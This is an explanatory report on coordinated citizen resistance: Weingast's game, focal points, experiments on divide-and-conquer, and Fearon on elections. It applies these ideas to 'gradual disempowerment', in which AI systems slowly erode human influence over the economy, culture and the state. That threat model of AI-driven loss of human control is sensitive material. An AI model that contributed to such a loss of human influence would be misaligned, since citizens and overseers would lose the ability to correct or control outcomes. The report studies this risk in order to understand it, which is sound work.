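# Citizen coordination against clear violations, and the lack of clear lines in AI-driven loss of human influence

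## The question and the ideas it rests on

Most rulers command more force than any one citizen, so a ruler who could deal with citizens one at a time could ignore most of the limits on his power. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued that limits hold when the ruler expects citizens to resist together, and that citizens can do so only if they agree on what counts as a violation. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have described how people might lose influence over their governments and economies without anyone seizing power, as institutions hand one task after another to machines until human labour and consent no longer matter much. If both ideas are roughly right, citizens may fail to resist this loss together, because it comes in small pieces and may never include an act that enough of them would call a violation.

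If a president cancels an election a month before the vote, it is clear who did it and when. People who disagree about taxes, religion and the president's record can still agree that it happened and that the constitution forbids it, and each of them can be fairly sure that the others have noticed. AI could instead reduce people's influence through many small steps over a decade. A tax office lets an AI system choose which returns to audit, a bank lets one decide on loans, a ministry has one draft its regulations, and a law firm stops hiring juniors because software does their work. Each step has a reason, often a good one, such as fairer audits or cheaper loans. By the end of the decade, people may have far less say over how they live, but nobody could name the day they lost it, and it is unclear what they would rally against.

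Cancelling the election is a *transgression*, an act by which a ruler or other powerful party breaks a limit on what it may do to citizens. Each citizen can then *challenge*, which means resisting despite the harm to herself, or *acquiesce*, which means letting it pass. A lone challenger may lose her job or her liberty while the ruler stays in power. In a large crowd she is safer, and the crowd may win. How much a crowd can do depends on its *leverage*, which is citizens' ability to harm the powerful party's interests by withholding work, taxes, votes, military service or obedience.

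### Acting together without a plan

In a *coordination problem*, each person wants to act only if enough others act too. Someone who would march only if enough others marched faces one. Most such problems are harmless. In *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis gives the example of guests dressing for a party. Each guest is happy to wear a tuxedo or a clown suit if the others do, but doesn't want to be the only one. So each guest chooses an outfit by guessing what the others will wear, while they do the same.

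An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. Driving on the right is an equilibrium in the United States, and driving on the left is one in Britain, because a driver who switched sides alone would only put himself in danger. Lewis points out that the highway patrol hardly matters here, since a driver who expected everyone else to drive on the left would do so too, whatever the fine. People keep to their side because they expect others to, and they expect this because they have seen others do it many times before.

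An equilibrium need not be good for the people in it. Lewis borrows a case from Rousseau, in which hungry people in a wilderness can catch stags if they all hunt together but only rabbits if they hunt alone. If even one person deserts the stag hunt, the stag escapes. If everyone expects the others to hunt rabbits, it is sensible for each person to do the same, and they may eat badly for years although they would all prefer the stag. A population can be stuck with a bad ruler in the same way, because nobody gains by starting the joint resistance that most people favour.

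The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studied how people settle on one course of action when several would do and they cannot talk it over. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, he describes puzzles he gave to people he knew. In the best known, you must meet someone in New York City. You have not agreed on a place or time, you cannot communicate, and the other person has the same instructions. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. They had found a *focal point*, the option people expect each other to choose because it stands out.

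Schelling called his sample unscientific, and he suspected that Grand Central was popular partly because his respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut. This supports his argument that what stands out depends on the time, the place and the people. A focal point can also fade. Marginal Revolution's *Is Grand Central Station still a focal point?* (2005) reports that its writer had not been inside the building for some twenty years and usually got off the train at Penn Station.

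Two of his lesser-known results bear more directly on political resistance. One is that a meeting place works better when it is the only one of its kind. He gave people a map with a single house and many crossroads and asked them to find each other on it. The eleven who went to the house all met, while the four who went to crossroads each picked a different one and met nobody. A crossroads is a reasonable place to meet, but if there are several and none stands out, people scatter among them.

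In the other puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax, again without talking. Most chose to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people in both roles fell back on a cruder even split, although the details were arguably relevant to a fair division. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping that citizens will converge on a subtle standard of misgovernment, although a puzzle on paper with small stakes is very different from a revolt.

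Convergence of this kind needs *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose a couple lose each other in a department store where a large sign tells separated customers to meet at the information booth. Each has seen the sign, knows that the other must have seen it, and knows that the other knows this. The sign is a *public signal*, an event that all citizens (here, all customers) see and know that the others see. If a shop assistant had instead whispered the same advice to each of them separately, both would know about the booth, but neither could be sure that the other did, so one of them might wait by the car.

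Schelling applied this to uprisings. When the authorities can arrest leaders, a crowd needs some other way to know when to act, and he thought "incidents" provided it. When everyone hears about a killing or an insult at once, each person can expect others to be in the street that night. Even a deep grievance doesn't create that expectation if everyone holds it privately.

He also concluded that people can hold to a limit without a formal agreement only if it differs in kind from the alternatives. His example was poison gas, which Britain and Germany did not use against each other in the Second World War, largely, he thought, by tacit understanding. A rule of no gas avoided the questions about how much, where and against whom that a rule permitting some gas would have raised. He made a similar point about neighbourhoods tipping from white to Black. Nobody could expect the process to stop at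 10, 30 or 60 per cent, because there was no percentage at which people would expect each other to make a stand.

Here, a *bright line* is a limit so clear that people who disagree about much else agree on whether it has been crossed. A *red line* is a limit that governments, firms and campaigns declare for AI, whether or not it is clear enough to be a bright line. For example, a government may announce a red line against "unacceptable" loss of control over AI systems, but its own experts may be unable to agree on whether a given case crosses it.

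Citizens who agree on where the line is may still not resist a ruler who crosses it, because some of them may profit from the violation. In *divide-and-conquer*, the ruler harms one group and gives another, the *beneficiary*, a share of the proceeds so that it does not resist. In Weingast's game, the citizens' problem is hard because of this possibility.

### Losing a democracy by legal steps

Slow loss of political control is familiar from recent history. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016) gave the name *executive aggrandizement* to the process in which elected leaders stay in office and weaken the checks on their power one by one, usually by legal means. For Bermeo, its defining feature is that every change either passes some kind of vote or comes as a decree from a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the people's choice.

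Bermeo contrasts aggrandizement with the *executive coup*, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution outright, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Such a coup is much like the earlier example of the cancelled election. She counts five executive coups in democracies during the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013, while aggrandizement became more common.

Turkey is one of her main examples. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won a large majority in 2002 and passed more than 500 laws in his first two years in office. In 2004 it changed the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing subjects the state considered controversial. In a 2010 referendum, voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power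 over the body that supervises judges, and within six months the government had removed more than 3,000 judges. A Turkish voter who objected to all of these measures would have had trouble saying which one to strike over.

Bermeo thinks this is part of why resistance tends to be weak. Changes to electoral commissions or district boundaries look too obscure to bring out a crowd. When judges and journalists protest, the government dismisses them as special interests. She writes that slow slides often lack the "bright spark" that sets off an effective call to action.

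Her second reason is that aggrandizement happens where a majority that supports it is already forming. In Ecuador, 82 per cent of voters backed Rafael Correa's proposal for an assembly to rewrite the constitution, in a period when poverty was falling fast. Where most citizens approve of what the leader is doing, they are not failing to coordinate when they don't resist, and a clearer violation might not have changed much. Her cases are not enough to tell the two explanations apart, and both probably applied in Turkey.

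The slide can sometimes be reversed. At the end of 2015 the Venezuelan opposition won a supermajority in the legislature, and Correa, after mass protests and local defeats, announced that he would not run in 2017. Bermeo concluded that citizens can regain power as long as some real electoral competition survives.

### Losing influence to AI systems

*Gradual disempowerment* is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace human participation, without any sudden takeover. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), written when most discussion of catastrophic AI risk concerned deliberate misuse or AI systems turning against their developers.

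They begin by asking why large social systems, though imperfect, serve people far better than they might. Part of the answer is that people control these systems explicitly, by voting, boycotting, striking and choosing what to buy. The larger part, they argue, is that these systems cannot run without people, and so have to keep people alive and reasonably able and willing to take part. We tend to overlook this dependence because nobody has seen a society without it.

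Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product in the United States, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI systems do the work, workers by default stop receiving that money, and firms have less reason to make what workers want.

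Culture has also depended on people to hold ideas and customs and pass them on. This limited how destructive those ideas and customs could become, because a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once machines can produce and spread ideas among themselves.

The dependence is easiest to see in states. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and rely less on taxing their citizens, have less need to listen to them. A state that collected most of its revenue from AI companies and policed its streets with machines would depend on its citizens even less. In this report's terms, its citizens would have lost leverage, which could happen while they still voted in regular elections.

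The process can happen, in the paper's words, "without any coordinated power-seeking" by the AI systems or anyone else. Each actor follows its own incentives. A company that keeps humans in charge of decisions loses business to competitors that don't, and a country that does so fears falling behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice the loss of influence and stop it, mainly because the three systems influence one another. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on shaping law and public opinion. Remedies can also backfire. If the state taxes AI profits and pays citizens an income, it makes up for their economic loss but gains economic power over people who used to hold some over it.

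The early stages they describe might even be pleasant, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to advise on legislation, write it and tell them what the existing law is. In the worse version, which they take seriously, people can no longer secure basic necessities, and humanity may die out.

The argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" is about incentives and is supported by historical analogy. Its conclusion depends on AI systems becoming better or cheaper than people in almost every role. The paper proposes ways of measuring human influence but leaves the measuring to later work. It lists as an open question where the thresholds lie beyond which human influence is "critically compromised", so it does not settle where a line should go. It also does not use Weingast's game, so applying that game to gradual disempowerment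 needs a separate argument.

Erdoğan's opponents could at least point to him as the person responsible. In the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, thousands of people may be responsible for the change, most of them managers and officials who each did something defensible. So one question is whether such a process ever produces a shared violation, an act or event that people with different interests would all recognise as the moment to mount a challenge.

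The other question is whether people could make a bright line on purpose, before they need it. Schelling's example of two parachutists gives some hope that they could. During the flight, one remarks idly that if he ever had to find someone down there, he would head for the highest hill. When the plane fails and they jump, both head for the hill, because each remembers the remark and knows that the other does too. This works even if the second man thought the idea was stupid, because nobody has suggested anything else. But both parachutists want to meet, whereas a company or government that gains from crossing a line has reason to propose a different one.

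## The coordination game behind Weingast's theory, and its laboratory tests

Weingast published a version of his game in a 1995 article on federalism and applied it to democracy in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). The players are a ruler and two citizens, A and B, who can each represent a group, such as a region or a party. The ruler moves first. He can leave both citizens alone, take from both, or divide and conquer by taking from one to benefit the other. A and B see what he has done, and each then decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to challenge or acquiesce. The transgression fails only if both challenge.

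In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) tested the game on students, using simple payoffs. If the ruler takes from a citizen and gets away with it, she loses 6 and he gains 3, because the seizure destroys half of what he takes. If he divides and conquers, he gives 1 of those 3 to another citizen. A citizen who challenges him loses 1, whether or not the challenge succeeds.

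| What happens | Ruler | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler leaves both alone, nobody challenges | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Ruler takes from both, nobody challenges | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ruler takes from A and shares with B, nobody challenges | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Both challenge | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose the ruler takes from A and shares with B. If A challenges, B gets 7 by challenging too and 9 by acquiescing. If A acquiesces, B gets 8 by challenging and 9 by acquiescing. B therefore acquiesces either way. A can foresee this, and because challenging alone would lower her payoff by 1 and achieve nothing, she also acquiesces, and the ruler gets 8 instead of 6.

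If the sovereign takes from both citizens, they are in Rousseau's stag hunt. Each gets 7 if they challenge together and 2 if neither does, while a lone challenger gets 1. A citizen who challenges therefore risks losing 1 for a chance to gain 5, so it is worth challenging if she thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will.

When the players meet only once, the game has three pure-strategy equilibria. In the first, the ruler takes from both citizens and neither resists, because neither expects the other to. In the second, he takes from A and shares with B, and in the third, he takes from B and shares with A, again without resistance. In the last two, he takes from only one citizen because he expects both to resist if he takes from both.

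The three players' total payoff is largest, at 22, when the ruler leaves both citizens alone, but this is not an equilibrium. The total is 19 under divide-and-conquer and 16 when the ruler takes from both. Even if the citizens would certainly unite against a ruler who took from both, they cannot stop him from taking from one.

### Why a beneficiary might resist

People usually live under a government for years, so what a beneficiary does today can affect how others treat her later. Weingast showed that if the game goes on indefinitely and the players are patient enough, the ruler may leave everyone alone.

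In this equilibrium, each citizen challenges any transgression, including one that benefits her, as long as the other citizen has always done the same. If either ever acquiesces, they permanently stop defending each other, and the ruler takes from both in every later period. B defends A because she will need A's help when the ruler targets her.

How patient must B be? The *discount factor*, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next period is worth now. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 today. Suppose the ruler takes from A and offers B her share. If B challenges alongside A, she gets 7 now and 8 in every later period. If she acquiesces, she gets 9 now and 2 in every later period. Challenging is at least as good if

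7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/4.

The general condition has three ingredients: the gift *g* that the beneficiary receives, the cost *c* of challenging, and the loss *s* that she suffers in each later period once mutual defence has collapsed. By acquiescing she gains *g* + *c* once and loses *s* in every period afterwards, so she challenges if

δ ≥ (*g* + *c*)/(*g* + *c* + *s*).

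Here *g* and *c* are both 1 and *s* is 6, which gives 2/8, the threshold that Cason and Mui report.

A threshold of 1/4 is low enough that a citizen who cared about next year only a third as much as this year would still meet it. Doubling the gift to 2 raises the threshold to 1/3. The condition is much more sensitive to *s*. If B expected to lose only 1 in each later period, δ would have to be at least 2/3. If she expected the ruler to keep taking from A and paying her, she would have no future loss to fear and would not challenge, however patient she was.

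That last belief can also be correct. Cason and Mui point out that the repeated game has another equilibrium, in which the ruler takes from A forever, B keeps the gifts, and neither resists. So patience makes joint resistance possible, but the citizens may still acquiesce.

### Constitutions as agreed lists

A citizen who follows Weingast's strategy must be able to tell whether a transgression has happened and whether the other citizen failed to challenge it. Suppose the ruler imposes an emergency levy on merchants. The merchants consider it illegal, but the landowners think it is an ordinary tax. The merchants challenge the ruler alone, lose, and conclude that the landowners won't defend them. When the ruler later seizes land, the merchants don't help the landowners resist. Mutual defence has collapsed even though the landowners, by their own reading of the law, did nothing wrong.

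Weingast thought that citizens were unlikely to solve this problem spontaneously, because their situations differ and each group would prefer a different list of what counts as a violation. A constitution can provide a shared list, and so can an elite pact, an agreement between the leaders of rival groups, often made in a crisis, about what none of them will tolerate. In Schelling's terms, the text is a focal point. A merchant can expect a landowner to resist a levy without Parliament's approval, because both know that the constitution forbids it.

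On this view, a constitution can limit a ruler without a stronger power to enforce it. Weingast calls such limits *self-enforcing* because officials respect them in their own interest. He and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield later took a similar approach to law itself in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014).

A clear list of limits on the ruler may not be enough for a constitution to enforce itself. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* gives three conditions. The constitution must publicly set sufficiently clear limits on the ruler, benefit both the ruler and the citizens who agree to it, and advance the interests of all the politically important groups. The last condition matters because a ruler can buy the help of any group that the constitution leaves out.

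### England in 1688

Weingast applied the theory to England's Glorious Revolution. The political class was split between Whigs and Tories. The Whigs wanted a strong Parliament and had tried to keep Charles II's Catholic brother, James, from inheriting the throne. The Tories supported the Crown and the Church of England. In the early 1680s Charles attacked the Whigs, partly by cancelling the charters of towns where they held power. Many Tories supported him and took over local offices. In the game's terms, the Whigs were the victims and the Tories the beneficiaries.

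James became king in 1685 and soon gave the Tories grievances of their own. According to *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, he threatened the Church of England's position, enlarged the standing army, promoted Catholic officers and tried to pack Parliament with loyalists. A packed Parliament could have voted him enough revenue to make him permanently independent of it, so his opponents stood to lose their leverage. In 1687 James suspended the laws against Protestant dissenters, many of whom leaned towards the Whigs, which looks like an attempt to find a new beneficiary. By 1688 most Whigs and Tories agreed that they had to unite against him.

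According to *The Glorious Revolution and the English Bill of Rights, 1688-89*, the birth of James's son finally brought the parties together. Until then the heir had been his Protestant daughter Mary, and James was 54, so a Tory who disliked his policies could wait for him to die. The birth meant that a Catholic dynasty might last for generations, which in the game means a much larger future loss from acquiescing. It was also a public signal, since the whole country heard about it, but it was not a transgression. The parties united when they did partly because their expectations about the future had changed.

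They invited Mary's husband, the Dutch leader William of Orange, who landed in November 1688 with a seasoned army, and James fled. In February 1689, William and Mary heard the Declaration of Rights before they accepted the throne. It listed James's offences and declared them illegal. Among other things, it forbade the Crown to suspend laws, raise money or keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

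Weingast argues that the Declaration helped solve the coordination problem. A Whig and a Tory who still disagreed about religion now had the same list of things a king could not do, and each could expect the other to have it in mind. Some items were much clearer than others. The ban on taxes that Parliament had not granted was easy to apply, but the Declaration also required Parliaments to meet "frequently" without saying how often, and Parliament didn't set an interval of three years until 1694.

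The two parties had united before anyone wrote the list, so the list cannot explain why they united. At most, it made the next joint challenge easier. Much of the force that removed James also came from abroad, so the revolution was not simply a victory for coordinated citizens.

Scholars also disagree about why the settlement lasted. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) rejects the view that clever institutions solved a coordination problem between rival elites. It instead credits the rise of landowners who earned their income from commercial farming and did not depend on royal favour. They wanted equal rights and open markets, and were able to oppose the king. Its evidence is which side people took at the start of the Civil War, more than forty years before the Declaration. If this is right, the leverage of the people who resisted mattered more than the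 text they agreed on.

Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, emphasise a change in who governed. Party ministries replaced the king's private advisers in initiating policy, and the Whigs who dominated these ministries had a programme of economic modernisation. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, is closer to Weingast. Using data on 750 members of the Restoration Parliament, he argues that the main achievement was a solid elite coalition with relatively settled views on the issues that had divided it. This is a form of coordination, but it need not have come from a written list of violations.

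It is hard to know from one revolution whether later kings kept within the Declaration because they feared a joint challenge or because they needed money that only Parliament could grant.

### The game in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can hold everything else fixed. In their first study, *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, Cason and Mui (2007) had students play the game without repeating it with the same partners. Leaders (the experimenters' term for rulers) refrained from transgressing only 7 per cent of the time. When citizens could send each other non-binding messages about whether they intended to resist, this share rose to between 25 and 37 per cent, depending on whether they sent the messages before or after the leader moved.

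The effect of messages is surprising under the simplest version of the theory, because a beneficiary who cares only about money should acquiesce whatever she has promised. Some people evidently give up a little money to stop a leader from robbing somebody else. Mary Rigdon and Doug Smith replicated the effect in a 2010 working paper, and Cason and Mui describe their additional treatments as further evidence that such preferences matter.

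The later study, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2014, tested whether playing repeatedly with the same people makes resistance easier. It involved 378 new students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia, and used data from 144 students in the 2007 study for comparison. Students played in groups of three, usually for about 50 periods, and those who began as leaders stayed leaders. The instructions avoided political language. "Person 1" picked an earnings table, and "Persons 2 and 3" then picked X or Y. Most students earned 25 to 40 US dollars at Purdue and 30 to 60 Australian dollars at Monash.

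In the baseline, the computer reshuffled the groups after every period, so each period was close to a one-time game. In other sessions, groups stayed together for 8 periods or for all 50. In another version, the experimenter rolled an eight-sided die after each period, and the group continued unless the roll was an 8. Cason and Mui ran each version with and without messages between the two citizens that the leader could not see.

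The table gives their average rates, in per cent, after the first twenty periods. *Joint resistance* is the share of divide-and-conquer attempts that both citizens challenged.

| How long groups stayed together | Leader transgressed, no messages | Leader transgressed, with messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period (baseline) | 92.5 | 75.3 | 7.1 | 14.8 |
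| 8 periods | 79.8 | 60.1 | 8.4 | 16.0 |
| Until the die came up 8 | 87.9 | 53.2 | 9.5 | 26.9 |
| All 50 periods | 67.4 | 44.3 | 14.0 | 22.4 |

The die sessions are the closest to Weingast's repeated game. A group had a 7/8 chance of continuing, which acts as a discount factor of 0.875, far above the 1/4 that his equilibrium of mutual defence requires. Yet most groups never achieved mutual defence. Without messages, leaders transgressed 87.9 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different statistically from the baseline.

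Leaders learned early which transgressions were safe. They seldom took from both citizens, and nearly half of their attempts to do so came in the first ten periods, when 69 per cent of those attempts met successful joint resistance. After the tenth period, 95.5 per cent of all transgressions were divide-and-conquer. The payoffs explain why. A leader who takes from both citizens gets 12 if he succeeds and 0 if he fails, so he does better by leaving everyone alone, for a sure 6, once the chance of joint resistance exceeds one half. Divide-and-conquer gets him only 8 if it succeeds, so it stops being worth trying once the chance of resistance reaches a quarter, but in most versions the average chance was well below that.

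This also means citizens don't have to resist every time to protect themselves. If leaders expected joint resistance to one divide-and-conquer attempt in three, they would no longer gain from such attempts on average.

### The leader also remembers

Weingast concentrates on how repeating the game helps citizens, who can reward each other for standing together. Cason and Mui argue that it helps the ruler too, because he can remember which beneficiary refused his gift and make her the next victim. Suppose A is the victim and B would like to help, even if B ended up worse off. If B challenges the ruler, he may turn on her in the next period, and she can't be sure that A will then refuse the gift. She may decide it is safer to accept.

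The students who played leaders behaved this way without prompting. Cason and Mui looked at groups that played eight periods and whose leader transgressed in at least six. In nine of these groups, only the beneficiary had resisted in the first period, and eight of the nine leaders then made her the victim. In another thirteen, both citizens had resisted, and ten of the leaders then made the former beneficiary the victim.

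To test whether this threat was discouraging resistance, the experimenters reshuffled the labels "Person 2" and "Person 3" after every period, so that the leader still faced the same two people but could not tell which had challenged him. In the eight-period groups, the share of beneficiaries who resisted rose from 12.8 to 30.2 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. Because nothing else changed, this is some of the best evidence in the study that fear of being singled out deters beneficiaries from resisting.

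Early resistance by a beneficiary often preceded good outcomes. In 26 of the 30 eight-period groups that settled on no transgression after the leader had tried divide-and-conquer, the beneficiary had resisted. But groups with public-spirited members would probably have done well anyway, so we can't infer from this count how much any single act of resistance achieved.

### What messages add

The messages helped mainly by showing the victim whether the beneficiary intended to resist too. Joint resistance never followed when neither citizen said that she intended to resist, and it followed at most 4 per cent of the time when only the victim did. When both did, it followed in 48 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the version of the game. The victim's message added little because everybody already knew that she had a reason to object.

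Citizens also challenged alone less often when they could exchange messages before acting. Lone challenges occurred in 28 to 42 per cent of divide-and-conquer cases without messages and in 22 to 29 per cent with them. In groups that stayed together for all 50 periods, messages raised joint resistance in the opening period from 25 to about 81 per cent.

Freer communication increases resistance further. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui 2015) reports that joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when citizens could write freely instead of sending a more restricted message. This is the highest rate of resistance to divide-and-conquer in these experiments, and it came from letting two people persuade each other, with no change in how clear the violation was.

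The advantage depends on privacy. In the 2007 study, citizens wrote different messages when the leader could read them, and leaders used the messages to choose their victims. Cason and Mui conclude that rulers who divide and conquer have a reason to make their subjects' conversations visible. Their example is China's then-recent requirement that microblog users register under their real names.

In the sessions where groups stayed together for 50 periods and could send messages, the average transgression rate was 44.3 per cent, but individual sessions ranged from 10 to 94.4 per cent. Joint resistance ranged from zero to 88.9 per cent. A game with several equilibria could produce this pattern, since groups with the same rules and incentives can settle into different habits. This variation also makes the averages imprecise, because there were only six sessions of each kind, with nine students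 in each.

### Clarity without resistance

All the players in these experiments could see the payoffs, both citizens saw the leader's choice before responding, and everyone learned all the actions and earnings at the end of each period. Even so, about 93 per cent of divide-and-conquer attempts in the baseline met no joint resistance, and the rate of joint resistance averaged no more than 27 per cent in any version of the larger study. A clear violation is therefore not enough to produce joint resistance, at least when the leader can pay somebody to tolerate it.

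Clear violations did bring out joint resistance when both citizens lost, which is the source of the 69 per cent figure. So clarity may help a lot when people's interests already agree. But the experiments don't show how much it helps, because every transgression was equally clear, with no disputed ones for comparison. They also left out what Weingast thought constitutions provide. The players had no history and no document to refer to, and the instructions did not use words like "rights" or "theft". Real citizens might resist more readily because they have these things.

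Other features of the experiments make it hard to apply the numbers to politics. A student who challenged the leader lost a few cents, not her job or her liberty, which probably made resistance more common in the laboratory than it would be outside. But a challenge failed if even one person refused to join, whereas a real uprising can succeed while most of the population stays at home. The leader also kept his position after a successful challenge, and lost only his earnings for that period.

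In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015), Cason and Mui replaced each individual player with a small group that decided together, and found the same rates of resistance and transgression. This gives some support for using single students to represent social groups, though a few students are still very different from a political party.

Another experiment, by Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen, casts doubt on a different assumption of the theory, that rulers respond sensibly to the threat of resistance. Lower-status players could overthrow those above them, who could try to prevent this by sharing more. On average the threat did not stabilise the groups, because the high-status players shared too little. Groups did well when an overthrow happened to put generous people on top. In Weingast's equilibrium the threat is never carried out because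 the ruler takes it seriously, but the high-status players evidently often did not.

### When the violation is a matter of degree

In the games so far, a leader either transgresses or doesn't. Ackert, Gillette and Rider (2011), in *Cooperating to Resist Coercion*, let the size of the demand vary. They put 75 students into groups of five, in which one player could demand up to 25 francs, an experimental currency, from each of the other four, who had 25 francs each. The four could pay into a resistance fund. If it reached 13 francs, nobody had to meet the demand, but contributors still lost what they had paid in.

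The four players had no rule for which demands were unacceptable. Each had to decide when to resist and hope that the others had drawn the line in the same place. In theory, the player making demands should ask for 3 francs, because above that it is cheaper for the four to resist than to pay. In practice, the median demand was 8 francs. Very few demands under 3 francs met successful resistance, and nearly all demands above 10 did.

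Overall, the groups defeated 56 per cent of demands. When the researchers raised the threshold for the fund from 13 to 29 francs, the share defeated fell to 33 per cent and the median demand rose to 10. The players' predictions of how much money the fund would contain were off by only about 2 francs on average, so misjudging each other's willingness to pay was probably not their main difficulty. Each was also tempted to let the others pay.

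This is closer to ordinary politics, where the question is often how much a government may tax or restrict people. But every player could see the exact demand, and it fell equally on all four, so the leader could not buy off some players at the others' expense. Ackert and colleagues varied the cost of resisting but never gave players a rule for judging a demand. Repeating the game with a limit named in the instructions, say 5 francs, would show how much an agreed line helps players coordinate.

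## Why private losses and small steps go unanswered

In the games described so far, every player could see exactly what the ruler had done. Outside the laboratory, a citizen may know her own tax bill but not her neighbours', and if she is poorer this year, she may not know whether the government or a bad harvest is the cause. The political scientist James Fearon asked what happens to joint resistance when citizens know this little.

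Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, asks why citizens would need elections. If they can force a ruler to hold elections by threatening to rebel, they could use the same threat to demand low taxes and good roads. He works towards an answer through several models that differ mainly in what citizens can see. In each model, a ruler has an amount *v* to share out in every period, gives citizen *i* a share *x*ᵢ and keeps the rest. Each citizen then chooses whether to protest, which costs her *c*. If at least *k* of the *n* citizens protest, a new ruler replaces him.

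### A bargain that everyone can see

In the simplest model, all citizens see the whole division. One equilibrium is that the ruler keeps everything and nobody protests, since a single protester pays *c* and changes nothing. But restraint can also be an equilibrium, for the same reason as in Weingast's repeated game. Everyone protests if the ruler shortchanges anyone, and everyone expects that if they ever fail to do so, all later rulers will keep everything. Two conditions must hold:

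Σ*x*ᵢ ≤ δ*v*  and  *x*ᵢ ≥ *c*(1 − δ)/δ.

The first condition is that the ruler prefers keeping his smaller share for as long as he rules to grabbing *v* once and losing office. The second is that each citizen is willing to protest, because her share in all later periods is worth at least as much as she loses by protesting today.

Suppose there are ten citizens, *v* is 100 and δ is 0.9. The citizens can then get at most 90 a year between them, or 9 each if they split it equally, because the ruler's remaining 10 a year is worth 100 to him today, the same as grabbing everything. A citizen's 9 a year, starting next year, is worth 81 to her today, so she would give up as much as 81 to defend it. Someone whose agreed share was only 1 would give up no more than 9. The people who get least from a political bargain therefore have the least reason to fight for it.

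In other equilibria, only *k* citizens are organised, and they get positive shares while everyone else gets nothing. The fewer people it takes to depose the ruler, the more each insider can receive. Fearon thinks this resembles dictatorships that depend on a few groups, such as the army and large landowners.

He also raises the objection to his own equilibrium that, in a country of millions, nobody would notice if one person stayed at home. He suggests that the "citizens" may be better understood as groups that already act together, and that protesting becomes less burdensome as the crowd grows and can even become fun. If protesting were no burden at all once *k* people had turned out, the second condition would disappear.

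### Losses that only the victim sees

Now suppose each citizen sees only her own share. The ruler in the example can take one person's 9 and keep it. She may protest, but the other nine still have their shares and don't know she lost hers, so they don't join her. The ruler gains 9 at no risk, and he could do the same to anyone.

Fearon calls an equilibrium peaceful if no protest ever takes place. He proves that if citizens decide whether to protest based only on what they received in that period, every peaceful equilibrium leaves all of them with nothing.

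Citizens can do better if one person's protest can set off a general one, and Fearon constructs an equilibrium in which this happens. When anyone protests, everyone else joins in because they expect mutual defence to collapse if they don't. The victim protests because the ruler would otherwise give her less from then on. In theory, the citizens then get as much as they did when everything was public.

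But this requires that a single protester could bring down a government. Fearon considers this implausible in a large population, where some people are always protesting about something and the police can quietly clear away a handful of demonstrators before anyone hears about them. He therefore assumes that only the participants notice a protest of fewer than *m* people, where *m* is more than one. Citizens then get nothing again in every peaceful equilibrium, even if they remember the past. His proof doesn't cover equilibria with regular unrest, in which citizens might still get something.

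Each victim in this model knows what she has lost, and may be furious about it, but she has no way to learn that others have lost too, and they have no way to learn about her. A few organised groups, such as trade unions or churches, could spread this information, because their members share what they know and a protest by a whole union is hard to miss. Fearon adds that the same arrangement could equally well sustain an oligarchy, in which a few powerful groups police the ruler for their own benefit.

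### What an election calendar adds

Elections offer another solution, which works even for a large population without strong organisations. Fearon changes the model so that the ruler, after sharing out *v*, can hold a vote on whether he should stay. If he doesn't hold it, citizens can protest. If he does, everyone sees the totals, he chooses whether to step down, and then citizens can protest.

A citizen votes against the ruler if she received less than her agreed share. She doesn't need to know how anyone else fared, and in the model she loses nothing by voting. Everyone then learns from the published result how many others were dissatisfied. Citizens threaten to rebel only if the ruler cancels the vote, or if he loses it and stays. Either event is easy to see, because everyone knows the date of the election and the rule for winning it. With this threat, citizens can get as much as when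 everything was public.

Elections combine thousands of private grievances into a single vote count, and a deadline for holding them turns the vague duty to govern well into a specific duty to hold a vote on time. Citizens can then defend good government together without first agreeing on what it is.

Fearon's first version requires a unanimous vote to win, which is absurd in practice, but he shows that majority rule can give citizens the same amount on average. Under majority rule, the ruler gives larger shares to a bare majority and nothing to the rest, and the average stays the same only because the ruler picks a new majority at random each period. If he always favoured the same people, a permanent minority could get nothing while he kept to the electoral rules, so elections don't by themselves prevent divide-and-conquer.

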